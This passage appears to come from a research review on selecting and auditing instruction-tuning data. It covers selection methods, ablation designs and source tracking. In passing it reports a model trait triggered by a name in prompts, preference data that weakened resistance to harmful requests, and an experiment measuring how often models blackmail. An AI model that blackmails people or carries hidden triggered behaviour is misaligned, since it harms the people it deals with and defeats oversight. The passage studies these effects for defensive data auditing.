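Selecting data to improve a target task has similarly mixed results. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of representing examples and ways of choosing among them. Similarity to the target examples consistently predicted performance only when gradients were used to represent the examples. Gradient-based methods often did best on average when the selection budget was small, but their advantage shrank as the budget grew, and no method was always best.

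When the budget is very small, the highest-scoring examples may also be too similar to each other. If two nearly identical fraction problems score 0.80 and 0.79 and a geometry problem scores 0.60, a method that picks the two highest scores will choose both fraction problems. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested budgets as low as 0.5% of the data, about 1,350 examples. Several methods based on word overlap or internal representations did about as well as random selection. When the budget fell from 5% to 0.5%, performance dropped by 5.0% with LESS and by 3.2% with a method that also rewards variety.

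*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) points out that gradient scores can also change when someone rewords an example without changing its content. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the data usually beat models trained on all of it, but two of the selection methods ranked in opposite order on a test of chat answers and a test of reasoning. Beating the full dataset does not show that the scores were useful, since a random 10% might beat it too.

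### Preparing a fine-tuning set

Developers need to test the mixture they intend to use, because its parts can behave differently alone. Six datasets can form 63 combinations, which is usually too many to train. Developers can instead train on the full mixture and six variants, each with one dataset's answers rewritten by a different model. With three seeds each, this takes 21 runs. Rewriting is a better test than deletion here, because the Gemini results show that a trait can remain after the examples most closely connected with it are removed.

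The evaluations should cover behaviour that the data were not meant to change. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes preference data that improved general performance but made models less resistant to certain harmful requests, a problem that measuring only general performance would have missed. Some prompts should also reuse names, templates and system prompts from the training data, because the German behaviour appeared only when a prompt mentioned Michael.

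Recording which model wrote each answer also helps. Twenty models produced the OLMo 2 preference data, and removing the output of the four most problematic ones reduced harmful answers by 84%. The record should stay out of the training text, because the model could learn to link a trait to the source label. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different models, but they have not tested this.

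Testing a filter requires comparing it with randomly deleting the same amount of data, using several seeds for each. In the open-model blackmail experiment, three runs with the same data gave blackmail rates from 21% to 31%, partly because each run had only 150 test answers.
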